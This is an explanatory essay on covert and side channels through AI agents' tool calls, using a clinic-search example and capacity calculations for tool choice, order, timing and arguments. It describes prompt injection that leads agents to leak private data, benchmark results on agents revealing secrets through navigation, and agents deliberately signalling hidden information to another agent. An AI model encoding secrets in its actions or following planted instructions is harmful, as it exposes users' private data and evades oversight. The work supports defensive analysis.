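# Covert channels through an AI agent's choice of actions and tool arguments

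## Covert channels and the ways an agent's actions can carry information

A covert channel is a way of passing information that the designers of a computer system did not intend for communication and that its access rules do not govern. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when many people shared one machine and ran each other's programs on it. It now matters for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as search engines, browsers and mail programs, and read the results until they finish a task. After reading something private, an agent still has to search, click and fill in forms, and anyone who sees those actions may be able to work out what it read.

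### Lampson's bill

In the original case, from *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs another person's program, called the service, on confidential data. Ordinary access control keeps the service away from files the customer has not opened to it, but it does not protect the data the customer deliberately gives the service to work on. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill. If the program makes the amount depend on the customer's data, the owner can learn something about the data from the bill, while the customer sees only a believable amount. Lampson noted that a service that leaks data generally leaves no evidence, unlike one that computes badly, which leaves wrong results.

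Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and someone else can later read, such as a file in the owner's directory. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway, such as the bill. Covert channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, are things that exist for some purpose other than information transfer. His example was system load. A program that switches between heavy computation and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the change. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but according to information theory it can carry messages reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

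Later usage changed these categories. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses *covert storage channel* for one party writing to a location that another party later reads, and *covert timing channel* for one party varying its use of a resource so that the other observes different response times. Storage, which Lampson treated as a separate category, therefore now counts as covert. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also reclassifies the bill, retelling the story with it as the covert channel.

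Lampson had two remedies. The first is to remove the channel. Forbidding the service to call any other program would do this, but he judged that rule impractical, since even innocuous-looking calls to the operating system can leak. His workable version is masking, in which the caller decides what goes into each channel. To mask the bill, the customer computes it from the owner's published prices, and the service accepts or refuses it. To mask system load, the operating system must force the program's behaviour to match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or generating spurious disk accesses, which can be very inefficient. The second remedy, which is less wasteful, is to accept some leakage and reduce the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Lampson thought a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits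 or tens of bits. Steven Lipner, whose 1975 comment on the problem appears in lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

Masking requires a customer who can work out the correct bill. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can't, because the program is complicated and proprietary. She can judge only whether the bill is roughly plausible, so she can bound the channel but not remove it. Anyone who uses an agent is in much the same position. A user can see that a search query is sensible for the task, but he can't easily tell which of twenty sensible queries the agent would have sent if the private data had been different.

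### One turn of the loop, seen from outside

Suppose an agent with access to its user's email reads a hospital letter in the morning saying that the user has diabetes. In the afternoon, the user asks it to find a clinic near home with evening appointments. The diagnosis is still in the agent's context, the text that the model receives at every step.

In a typical turn, the model receives the instruction, the history of its earlier steps and the page now open in the browser. It returns a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "open" and a web address. The software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The browser agents in *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) ran this way. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern, which it calls an observe-reason-act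 loop, in the source code and execution traces of all four other agents it examined, including OpenAI's Codex. The hospital letter and the text of a stranger's website are then in the same context, and both influence the next call. An agent that is designed to carry its history from site to site does not meet Lampson's first requirement for a confined program, which was that it keep no memory from one call to the next.

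Suppose the assistant opens an online directory of clinics. The directory has separate pages for diabetes, asthma, heart disease and kidney disease, and a general list with a filter for opening hours. The site's operator sees only a log of requests, not the letter, the user's request or the model's reasoning. Quite a few features of that log could vary with the diagnosis.

| What an observer may see | In the clinic search | What blurs it |
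|---|---|---|
| Whether a call happens | The agent visits the directory, or never does | Requests that go missing |
| Which tool or option | It opens the diabetes page and not the general list | Options with overlapping meanings |
| How many calls | It compares two clinics, or nine | Stored copies of pages, merged duplicates |
| Their order | It checks eye care before dietary advice | Requests sent in parallel or reordered |
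| Their timing | It moves on at once, or after a pause | Variable delays in the network and the model |
| Their size | It fetches part of a brochure, or all of it | Software that always fetches the whole file |
| Argument values | It types a condition into the search box | Several wordings for the same need |

All the rows except the last follow the list of Liang and colleagues, who studied what a website can learn from an agent that transmits no sensitive text. The last row adds argument values, which can carry by far the most information because a free-text query can take many more forms than a choice among five links.

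Different observers can read different rows. The company behind a search tool gets the full query. A network operator who watches encrypted traffic may get only sizes, times and the addresses the agent contacts. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) defines a passive observer who can record clicks, scrolling and page views but can't see the user's request or alter the site. Any shop with ordinary analytics scripts can fill this role. The paper adds that trackers may log navigation even where only the destination site sees the typed text.

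Whether a system keeps a secret therefore depends on what a particular observer can observe. In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) give the example of a smart card, which draws its electricity from the terminal that reads it. A hostile terminal can measure the card's power consumption and perhaps learn what the card is computing. The same program would count as secure on an abstract machine with no power supply.

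### Who is sending, if anyone

Research on agents uses similar words for three different situations. In the first, as in Lampson's story, the leak is deliberate. An agent plans to get the diagnosis to a receiver and chooses actions that the receiver can interpret. For example, the clinic assistant might have four equally good clinics to look up and pick one to convey something to another agent at an insurance company. The two parties need a shared convention, which they can agree on beforehand or each guess. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents produced by learning are naturally open to this problem because no complete specification exists against which anyone could check them. His paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often agents do this.

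An attacker can also use an agent to leak information. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this works because the model receives everything it reads as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted material. In the clinic search, a patient review on the directory might contain a line asking AI assistants to mention the user's condition in their next request. The clinic assistant has all three parts of the "trifecta" that makes this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

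A user may not notice when an agent leaks information. *Silent Egress* (2026) used agents' network traffic, rather than their written answers, to track what left the system, and found that prompt-injected agents could send out sensitive information through tool calls. A safety test that checks only the final answer misses such a leak.

An agent can also leak information without anyone intending to send it. For example, the assistant may open the diabetes page simply because the user has diabetes and the page looks useful. Shahriar and colleagues built their benchmark around this case. Their agents learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another, where some options matched possible values of the fact and a general option would have completed the task just as well. Neither site contained hostile instructions, and the user had told the agent not to reveal personal details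 to any website. The agents still picked the option matching the secret in 61.1% of sessions. The rate depended heavily on the kind of secret, and the scenario closest to the clinic search was among the safest. When the secret was which health provider held the user's records, agents mostly avoided the revealing options and entered the details by hand in 88.1% of sessions. The average rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a medical assistant.

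Some experiments fall between these cases. In the attack studied by Liang and colleagues, the attacker plants a link that leads the agent to the attacker's own website, where the options are written so that each choice narrows down what the user wanted. Nobody orders the agent to reveal anything, and it picks the reference that suits its task, as it would on an honest site. But when Liang and colleagues compared different features of behaviour, the test pages also carried instructions about which resources to fetch, so the experiment partly measured whether agents complied. Results for the number or order of requests under these conditions reflect both the agent's obedience to a web page and its own habits.

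I would keep these apart when reading any percentage.

 

A high success rate for injected instructions shows that agents obey planted text, and a high rate on the *AgentTell* tasks shows that they act on what they know without considering who is watching. Neither rate shows whether an agent would set up a signal without being told to, or could do so without practice.

### Covert channel, side channel, plain copying

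The correct term also depends on who is sending. NIST's *covert channel* entry describes a channel that lets "two cooperating entities" transfer information against the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. A side channel has no cooperating sender, and an outsider infers the secret from an effect of the system's ordinary work. By this usage, an agent that means to send information has a covert channel, while the agent that innocently opens the diabetes page has a side channel. Injection comes closer to the covert case, since the attacker supplies both the receiver and, through the agent, the sender. In line with this usage, Shahriar and colleagues speak of a "behavioural side channel". Liang and colleagues call their version a "behavioral covert channel", although its agent doesn't knowingly cooperate with anyone.

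A researcher studying a covert channel should measure the most information it could carry, because a cooperating sender can choose signals to suit the channel. For a side channel, the researcher should measure leakage, which is the information an observer gains from how the agent actually behaves and may be much less.

Plain copying is simpler than either. If the assistant types "diabetes" into a form that goes to an advertiser, the message itself contains the secret. Roh and colleagues classify such disclosures by whether the agent types or navigates, and by whether the disclosure is explicit or needs an inference. In their example, a shopper is looking for glucose test strips and has emails that also mention a divorce. The agent may type "recently divorced" into the search box, or "single mom", which implies much the same thing. It may also click a filter labelled "Recently Divorced", or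 scroll through a section for single mothers without typing anything. A check that searches typed text for the secret's exact words would catch only the typed phrase "recently divorced". In their tests on Amazon and eBay, agents disclosed information through navigation five times as often as through text.

Programming-language research has long used the term "implicit flow" for the cases that such filters miss. Sabelfeld and Myers distinguish an explicit flow, in which a program copies a secret value into a public variable, from an implicit flow, in which the secret decides which instruction runs. In their two-line example, a public variable starts at 0, and the program sets it to 1 only if a secret number is odd. The program never copies the secret, but anyone who reads the variable learns whether the number is odd. This is also true when the program leaves the variable at 0. An agent's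 choices carry information in the same way. If the assistant would have opened the kidney page for a kidney patient, a visit to the directory without a request for that page is evidence against kidney disease.

Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on the policy in force. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, points out that the same flow can be a covert channel under a policy that forbids all communication between two parties and an authorised message under a policy that allows some. The shopper's diabetes is relevant to buying test strips, but the divorce is not. The clinic user may be happy for a clinic to have the diagnosis but object to the directory having it.

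### Bits, entropy, mutual information and noninterference

The unit of information, the bit, comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which credits the word to J. W. Tukey. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Two such questions can identify one of four equally likely diagnoses, so the diagnosis carries two bits. Ghahramani's *Information Theory* (2000) gives the example of a visitor who has forgotten which of 32 apartments a friend lives in. A neighbour mentions that it is on the top floor, which leaves 8. The remark carries two bits because it halves the number of possibilities twice.

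Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. It measures how uncertain someone is before seeing anything, and is zero only when one possibility is certain. Shannon's formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Suppose the directory's operator knows that half of all visitors have diabetes, a quarter have asthma, an eighth have heart disease, and an eighth have kidney disease. The entropy is then 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for four equally likely conditions, because the operator can already make a fair guess.

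Mutual information is the amount of that uncertainty an observation removes, averaged over everything the observer might see. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the secret X that remains once the observer has seen Y. Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* article describes it as the expected reduction in the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X. In the earlier example of four equally likely diagnoses, if the assistant always opens the matching page, the log removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 2 bits. If it uses the general list half the time, whatever the diagnosis, the operator learns 2 bits in half the visits and nothing in the rest, which averages to 1 bit. If it always uses the general list, the mutual information is zero. Shannon proved that an observation never increases uncertainty on average, though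 a single one can. For example, if the operator puts asthma at 90% and heart disease at 10%, then sees a request that is nine times as likely to come from a heart patient as from an asthma patient, the odds become even and the operator is less certain than before.

Noninterference is the strict requirement that changing the secret changes nothing the observer can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits the concept to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer and gives a test for it. A tester takes the sequence of actions a system has processed, deletes every action by the party that must not influence the observer, runs the system on the rest, and compares the observer's outputs from the two runs. If they ever differ, the system is not secure. When the secret is data rather than actions, Sabelfeld and Myers say the usual method is to compare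 two runs that differ only in their confidential input. The clinic assistant would run once with a letter about diabetes in the inbox and once with a letter about asthma. Noninterference holds for the directory's operator if the two logs are the same for every such pair of letters.

Language models complicate the comparison because the same input can produce different actions on different runs. Two logs may differ by chance, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Shahriar and colleagues define their side channel in that form. Write S for the secret, O for the action in the website's log, and V for whatever else the operator already knows, such as cookies. A channel exists if, for some pair of secrets s and s′ and some action o,

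Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v),

with the task and the page held fixed. If the two sides are equal for every action and every pair of secrets, the mutual information between the secret and the action, given what the operator already knew, is zero.

A single log cannot establish that a channel exists. An assistant that opens the diabetes page might open it for everyone, perhaps because it comes first in the list. In that case the request reveals nothing, even if the user has diabetes. Shahriar and colleagues therefore ran the same task with agents that had never learned the secret, and subtracted the rate at which those agents picked the matching option anyway. Two decades earlier, Sabelfeld and Myers made the corresponding point about ordinary programs, that confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could have, and that monitoring one run shows only the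 branch the program took.

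## How channel capacity is calculated, and what it gives for an agent's tool calls

The mutual information between a secret and a website's log depends on how the agent behaves, and in the clinic example it ranged from zero to two bits. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any sender could achieve with the same signals and the same observer. An analyst can calculate capacity without knowing the agent's habits or intentions, but needs to know which signals are possible and how much noise there is.

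### The maximum over all senders

Write X for the signal that the sender chooses and Y for what the observer sees. Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy channel as

C = max I(X;Y) = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)],

where the maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the sender could use its signals. The sender can't alter the noise, but it can favour the signals that survive it.

Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally common, and flips one digit in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information per second, because each digit carries one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after it arrives, H(X|Y), which is 0.081 bits. Subtracting only the ten expected errors would give 990 bits per second, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a receiver who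 ignored the line and tossed coins, even though that receiver learns nothing from the line. Shannon also proved that codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below the capacity C, but not above it.

Noise can also affect only one of the signals. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which an update goes through only if every user agrees to it. A user with access to secrets can signal to one without access by vetoing an update or agreeing to it. A veto always gets through, but the receiver sees an agreement only if nobody else vetoes. With thirteen other users who each veto 5% of the time, an agreement gets through in 51% of attempts, and the capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.33. Random vetoes also delay honest users, who need an average of 2.2 attempts to complete an update at that rate. Moskowitz and Kang used the example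 to show that adding noise to weaken a channel can also slow the system down.

A website's log has the same lopsided noise when a cache handles some of the agent's requests, because the log omits those requests but never records one the agent didn't make.

### Signals that take different lengths of time

When every signal lasts equally long, the capacity per second is the capacity per signal multiplied by the number of signals per second. Shannon's example is a teletype with 32 symbols, each carrying 5 bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. An agent's tool calls vary in duration. Reading a local file may take a fraction of a second and a web search several seconds, so an agent that uses quick calls more often can fit more signals into the same period.

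Shannon dealt with this by counting how many different sequences fit into a long stretch of time. Take a channel without noise and with two signals, one lasting 1 unit and the other 2. Let N(t) be the number of sequences that last exactly t units. Every such sequence ends either with the short signal, after t − 1 units of earlier signals, or with the long one, after t − 2 units. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

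The counts run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and reach 89 at ten units. In the long run they grow by a constant factor x per unit of time, and putting xᵗ in place of N(t) and dividing through gives

1/x + 1/x² = 1.

The positive solution is x ≈ 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit of time. A short message carries slightly less per unit. There are 89 sequences that last ten units, so choosing one of them conveys log₂ 89 ≈ 6.5 bits, or about 0.65 bits per unit.

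Moskowitz and Kang give a second formula for the capacity per unit of time, which leads to the same answer here. They divide the mutual information per signal by the average duration of a signal, E(T), and maximise the ratio:

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T).

If the sender uses the two signals equally often, each carries 1 bit and lasts 1.5 units on average, which gives 0.67 bits per unit. If it uses the short signal 62% of the time, each signal carries 0.96 bits and lasts 1.38 units on average, so the rate rises to 0.69 bits per unit. A cooperating sender would look for that mixture, but an agent that is only doing its task has no reason to use it.

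The method also works when rules limit which signal can follow which. Shannon applied it to the telegraph, where a dot takes 2 units of time, a dash 4, a space between letters 3 and a space between words 6, and no space may follow another. The capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time. Agents work under similar rules. For example, they cannot open a search result before they have searched. Each such rule reduces the number of possible sequences.

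### Information carried by timing alone

A sender can encode a whole message in the timing of identical signals. The standard result is from *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996). In its model, the sender releases packets into a queue, and a server handles them one at a time, taking a random time on each. The receiver sees only when packets leave. For an agent, the packets could be tool calls, and the server could be the company that answers them.

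The result has a simple form when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. Let μ be the average number of packets the server can handle per second and λ the average number that pass through it. Ferrante, Quek and Win, in *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, restate the capacity as

C(λ) = λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second.

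Sending more packets gives the sender more events to time, but packets that wait behind one another lose their original spacing. Capacity is highest when the sending rate λ is μ/e, or about 37% of the server's maximum rate μ, and it is then μ/e nats per second. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per average service time. If a search tool takes two seconds per query on average, the limit is about 16 bits per minute.

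At the best rate, the timing of one call carries 1.44 bits. The formula gives a higher figure when calls are rarer, because the random delay is then small compared with the gaps between them. With one call per hundred service times, the figure is 6.6 bits. Slowing an agent down below the best rate therefore reduces the bits that timing can carry per second but increases the bits per call.

Anantharam and Verdú showed that exponential service times give the lowest capacity of all service-time distributions with the same average, and that feedback does not increase that capacity. *Robust decoding for timing channels*, by Sundaresan and Verdú, shows that a receiver that decodes as if service were exponential can still reach μ/e nats per second whatever the true distribution, as long as the service statistics are stable over time. Irregular delays therefore do not close the channel by themselves.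 If a server deliberately adds delay that is on average as long as the service itself, the rate the paper proves achievable falls by half, but no finite delay reduces that rate to zero.

Timing also carries information beyond what the packets contain. In an earlier paper of the same title, Anantharam and Verdu (1994) considered a queue whose packets are single bits and whose server handles μ of them per second. Its capacity is higher than μ bits per second, because the receiver learns from the arrival times as well as from the bits. An analyst calculating the capacity of an agent's calls therefore has to account for their timing as well as their possible contents.

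The 1996 result requires the sender to have an unlimited supply of packets ready to send. Ferrante and colleagues dropped this requirement and studied a sender who only delays packets that someone else generates, as an agent might delay calls that its user's requests make necessary. They found the same maximum, μ/e, but the sender approaches it only by keeping the queue almost always full, which needs unlimited storage for waiting packets. Neither version fits an agent that works step by step very well. Such an agent usually waits for one result before making the next call, so its calls rarely queue, and it stops after tens of calls, while the theory is about very long transmissions. The result is still useful as a rough guide to scale, which is a few bits per call rather than hundreds.

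### Rating and finding channels in the 1980s

The US Department of Defense once used rates of this kind to judge whether a computer was fit for classified work. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) called a covert channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because many slow channels were so deeply embedded in a system's design that removing them would cost too much. The criteria also said that a system should, wherever possible, let administrators audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that auditing could cover channels whose removal would hurt performance.

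None of these thresholds depends on how valuable the secret is or how long the channel stays open. A 128-bit encryption key leaks in just over two minutes at 1 bit per second, and in about 21 minutes at the audit threshold. Moskowitz and Kang also objected to the standard's use of "bandwidth" to mean capacity. In communication theory, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a continuous signal occupies, and capacity depends on both bandwidth and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

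An analyst has to find a covert channel before rating it. Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a systematic search, which UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still includes among the detection methods. The analyst draws a table with a row for every attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and a column for every operation a program can perform. A cell gets an R if the operation can reveal something about the attribute and an M if it can modify the attribute. In a small example from UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, the operations are read, write, destroy and create. The row for a file's existence has an M under destroy and create and an R under read, so one program might create or delete a file while another tries to read it and learns which happened.

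Some connections are indirect. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation consults the password file and then changes the record of who is active, and a second operation reads that record. The second operation never accesses the password file, but what it reads may depend on a password. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file in the second operation's column, and repeats this process until no new entries appear. Rows that don't have both an R and an M can then be discarded. For the remaining rows, the analyst must check that the sender can change the attribute, that the receiver can detect the change, and that the two can start and stay synchronized. Kemmerer wrote that this last part takes imagination and insight.

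Kemmerer tried the method on a toy system with eight file operations. Five attributes had both marks, and two of them were possible storage channels. For the other three, the two programs could already communicate legally, the receiver learned nothing new, or the sender and receiver were the same program. For timing channels, he added a clock and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. Two programs that take turns can then communicate through how long each keeps the processor. According to UT Austin's slides, the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. But Kemmerer's own example suggests that it can find a timing channel if the analyst has thought to include the clock.

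Kemmerer calculated rates for this timing channel under ideal conditions, with 1 millisecond to switch between programs and a clock accurate to 1 microsecond. Sending one bit per turn gave 998 bits per second. Packing more bits into each turn raised the rate to a peak of 6,369 at eight bits, but longer turns then reduced it to 243 at sixteen. He described these figures as strict upper bounds because noise could only lower them, but they apply to only one way of coding. If the sender may choose any whole number of microseconds from one upwards, Shannon's equation for signals of unequal length gives about 7,570 bits per second. Trying out particular codes can therefore underestimate capacity, even when the analyst assumes ideal conditions.

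### Short messages over a channel of zero capacity

Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang illustrated this with a noiseless channel that carries one bit per use. The first use takes 1 tick of the clock, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. After n uses the sender has delivered n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Their other example also has zero capacity, although it delivers 100 bits without error in the first tick and only noise after that.

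Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers supplement capacity with a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits a covert message may have, and how quickly and accurately it may arrive, before the leak becomes intolerable. For example, a designer should decide whether it matters if a ten-bit secret takes a second or a week to leak. They left the limits to be chosen for each system, and allowed for stricter ones where the data is more sensitive. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later drew a related distinction between systems whose security fails once a small fixed amount of information leaks and systems whose security fails only if information leaks continuously and fast enough. Like Moskowitz and Kang, it challenges Shannon capacity as the measure of a covert channel.

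When an agent handles a password or a diagnosis, the main risk is that a small, fixed leak can expose the secret, which is often shorter than a sentence. Because the agent also runs for only minutes, the total number of bits leaked in a run is a more useful figure than the number per second.

### One guess at the secret

Another difficulty with mutual information is that it averages over cases that may matter very differently. Suppose a door code is one of 65,536 equally likely numbers, so it holds 16 bits. On each run, one agent has a one-in-eight chance of sending the whole code to an outsider, and otherwise sends a fixed message. A second agent always reveals only the last three binary digits of the code. The first agent leaks 2 bits on average and the second leaks 3, so the second ranks as worse by mutual information. But a burglar with a single attempt at the door gets in about one time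 in eight after watching the first agent, and one time in 8,192 after watching the second.

Min-entropy leakage is the measure suited to that burglar. Smith (2011) surveys the theory, which starts from how vulnerable a secret is to being guessed in one try. Course slides from Boston University define this vulnerability as the probability of the likeliest value,

V(X) = max Pr[X = x],

and the min-entropy as log₂(1/V(X)). If half the visitors to the clinic directory have diabetes, the operator's best guess is right half the time, and the min-entropy is 1 bit, although the Shannon entropy in that example was 1.75 bits. The leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation improves the chance of a correct guess:

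L = log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)],

where V(X|Y) is the average chance of guessing correctly after seeing Y. For the first agent with the door code this comes to about 13 bits, and for the second to 3 bits, which is the order a burglar would expect. When the clinic assistant uses the general list on half its visits and four diagnoses are equally likely, the operator's chance rises from 1/4 to 5/8. The min-entropy leakage is 1.3 bits, compared with 1 bit of mutual information.

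*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate in the field over the merits of the two measures. The choice depends on what the observer can do with a guess. For example, a thief gets only one try if the card is blocked after one wrong PIN, but an advertiser building a profile can act on a slight change in the odds.

If the observer can see at most N different outcomes, neither the mutual information nor the min-entropy leakage can exceed log₂ N. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the observation, which is at most log₂ N for N outcomes. For min-entropy leakage, let V(X) be the chance of guessing X correctly without seeing anything. The probability that a given outcome occurs and the observer then guesses correctly is at most V(X), so the total over N outcomes is at most N × V(X). Seeing a log with eight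 possible contents can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most eight, however the agent chooses between them.

### Counting what one run could carry

Counting the possible sequences of tool calls gives an upper limit on what an observer can learn. The calculation needs no probabilities, so it works for an agent whose behaviour nobody can specify. Suppose an agent makes exactly twenty calls, each to one of eight tools, and an observer sees the name of every tool in order. There are 8²⁰ possible sequences, which equals 2⁶⁰, so the observer can learn at most 60 bits. This count already includes the order of the calls, so adding more bits for order would count it twice. If the agent can stop early, counting all sequences of up to twenty calls raises the limit only to 60.2 bits.

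An observer who sees less can receive fewer bits. If a log records only how often the agent used each tool, there are 888,030 possible sets of counts, which can carry at most 19.8 bits. If the task fixes five distinct calls and leaves only their order open, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, which can carry at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits.

A text argument of 64 characters, each from an alphabet of 64 symbols, can hold 64⁶⁴ different values. Each character carries up to 6 bits, so the argument carries up to 384 bits. That is more than six times what an agent can convey through the order in which it calls twenty different tools once each.

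| What the agent can vary | Distinguishable outcomes | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it makes one particular call | 2 | 1 |
| How many calls it makes, from 0 to 20 | 21 | 4.4 |
| The order of five fixed, distinct calls | 120 | 6.9 |
| How often it uses each of eight tools in twenty calls | 888,030 | 19.8 |
| Which tool it uses at each of twenty calls | 2⁶⁰ | 60 |
| The text of one 64-character argument | 2³⁸⁴ | 384 |

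If all twenty calls had such an argument, the names and text together could carry at most 20 × (3 + 384) = 7,740 bits, a little under a kilobyte. Sending a 128-bit key through the names alone would take at least three runs, while a single argument could hold three keys.

The 1985 thresholds fit tool calls poorly because the same agent can fall at either end of the scale, depending on whether its observer sees arguments. If the twenty calls take five minutes, 60 bits come to 0.2 bits per second, which is acceptable in most settings under the 1985 standard, though fast enough to audit. One full text argument every three seconds gives 128 bits per second, which counts as high.

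Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, builds similar arithmetic into a filter for agents' outgoing messages. Metere, of the company Enclawed, allows up to 6 bits per character for encoded text and log₂(N!) bits for the order of N distinguishable images. The filter gives each destination an account that refills at a set rate, and it delays or blocks suspicious messages when the account is empty. Metere accepts that the total capacity can't be zero, because an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

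Metere also measures how much information gets through the filter. An encoder hides random bits in a message, the filter processes it, and a decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover them. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, corrected because small samples make unrelated data look slightly related. Metere prefers this to the common shortcut of calculating capacity from the decoder's accuracy. On a destroyed channel, accuracy still varies around 50% by chance, so the shortcut gives a small capacity where none exists. But a result of zero applies only to the encoder and decoder tested, and another pair might do better, so these measurements are best read as lower limits on capacity. Counting outcomes gives an upper limit. The true capacity lies between the two limits, which can be hundreds of bits per call apart for an agent that writes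 free text.

### Repeated runs

The ceilings for separate runs add up if the observer can connect the runs. If each run has 2⁶⁰ possible logs, two runs have 2¹²⁰ possible pairs of logs, and k runs can reveal at most 60k bits. The runs also can't reveal more bits about a secret than the secret contains. A hundred visits to the clinic directory can disclose at most 2 bits about which of four equally likely diagnoses the user has, though they may disclose much else about the user.

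A cooperating sender can use repetition to deliver a long secret in pieces, and when an agent leaks by accident, repetition lets an observer average out the noise. Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally likely, and the agent's choice of page matches the secret 60% of the time. One visit reveals only 0.03 bits and gives the observer a 60% chance of guessing correctly. Going by the majority of visits raises that chance to 85% after 25 visits and 98% after 101. A leak that looks negligible in a single test can therefore disclose the secret to a site that the agent visits every day.

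The calculation assumes that each visit is an independent trial and that the observer is passive. Real agents may repeat the same mistake, for instance because they favour the first item on a page, and then extra visits help the observer less. A website can also change its options after each visit based on the agent's earlier choices, as in the attack that Liang and colleagues studied. If the site offers the same two options every time, an agent that always chooses accurately reveals 1 bit in total. If the site halves the remaining possibilities at each visit, ten accurate choices are enough to single out one of a thousand conditions. The ceiling for ten visits is 10 bits in both cases, but how much of it the observer uses depends on which options the site offers.

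### Why the ceilings are so high

Most of the sequences in the count would be useless to the user. The 2⁶⁰ ways of making twenty calls include runs in which the agent sends the same email twenty times or never opens the file it is supposed to edit. If the agent has a real choice at only three of the twenty steps, between two tools each time, there are eight plausible runs and the ceiling drops to 3 bits. Likewise, very few of the 2³⁸⁴ strings would pass as a search query, and even fewer as a query for an evening appointment at a clinic.

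Even when the agent has a real choice of tool, its choice depends mostly on things other than the diagnosis, which may include the wording of the request, the layout of a page or randomness in how the model generates text. These influences are noise to an observer trying to learn the diagnosis. Using the full 60 bits would also require a shared code covering every sequence, which an agent that leaks by accident does not have. Only experiments can show how much such an agent leaks, and they have found that the amount differs greatly between choices, order and timing.

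The ceilings still matter because a deliberate sender could aim for them. They can also be too low, because each one covers only the features the analyst listed. A ceiling limits the whole agent only if that list includes everything the observer can see. One calculated from tool names alone does not hold for an observer who can also read the arguments. If each of the twenty calls can follow either a short or a long pause, and the observer can tell the two apart, the 60 bits become 80. Even a low ceiling does not show that a leak is harmless, since some secrets consist of a single bit.

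### What the older models assume

Shannon's discrete channel has a finite set of symbols, fixed in advance. A tool menu is such a set as long as no tools are added. A search box can hold an enormous number of different texts, and the receiver determines which of them count as different signals. A person may treat two wordings of the same query as one signal, while a program that compares characters may treat them as two. The analyst can still count every string, as in the figure of 384 bits, but the resulting limit is far above what an agent could send while its searches still looked normal.

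Calculating capacity also requires a table of noise probabilities, one for each pair of sent and received signals. Moskowitz and Kang mostly worked with channels where those probabilities stay the same and no use of the channel affects the next. But an agent's next action depends on its whole context, including its earlier actions. Its habits may also change when the developer updates the model or the user rewrites the instructions, so an estimate from last month's runs may not hold for this month's. Moskowitz and Kang note that an analyst can often get an upper bound on the capacity of a channel with memory by analyzing a version without memory. An analyst who counts eight freely chosen tools at every step is in effect doing this.

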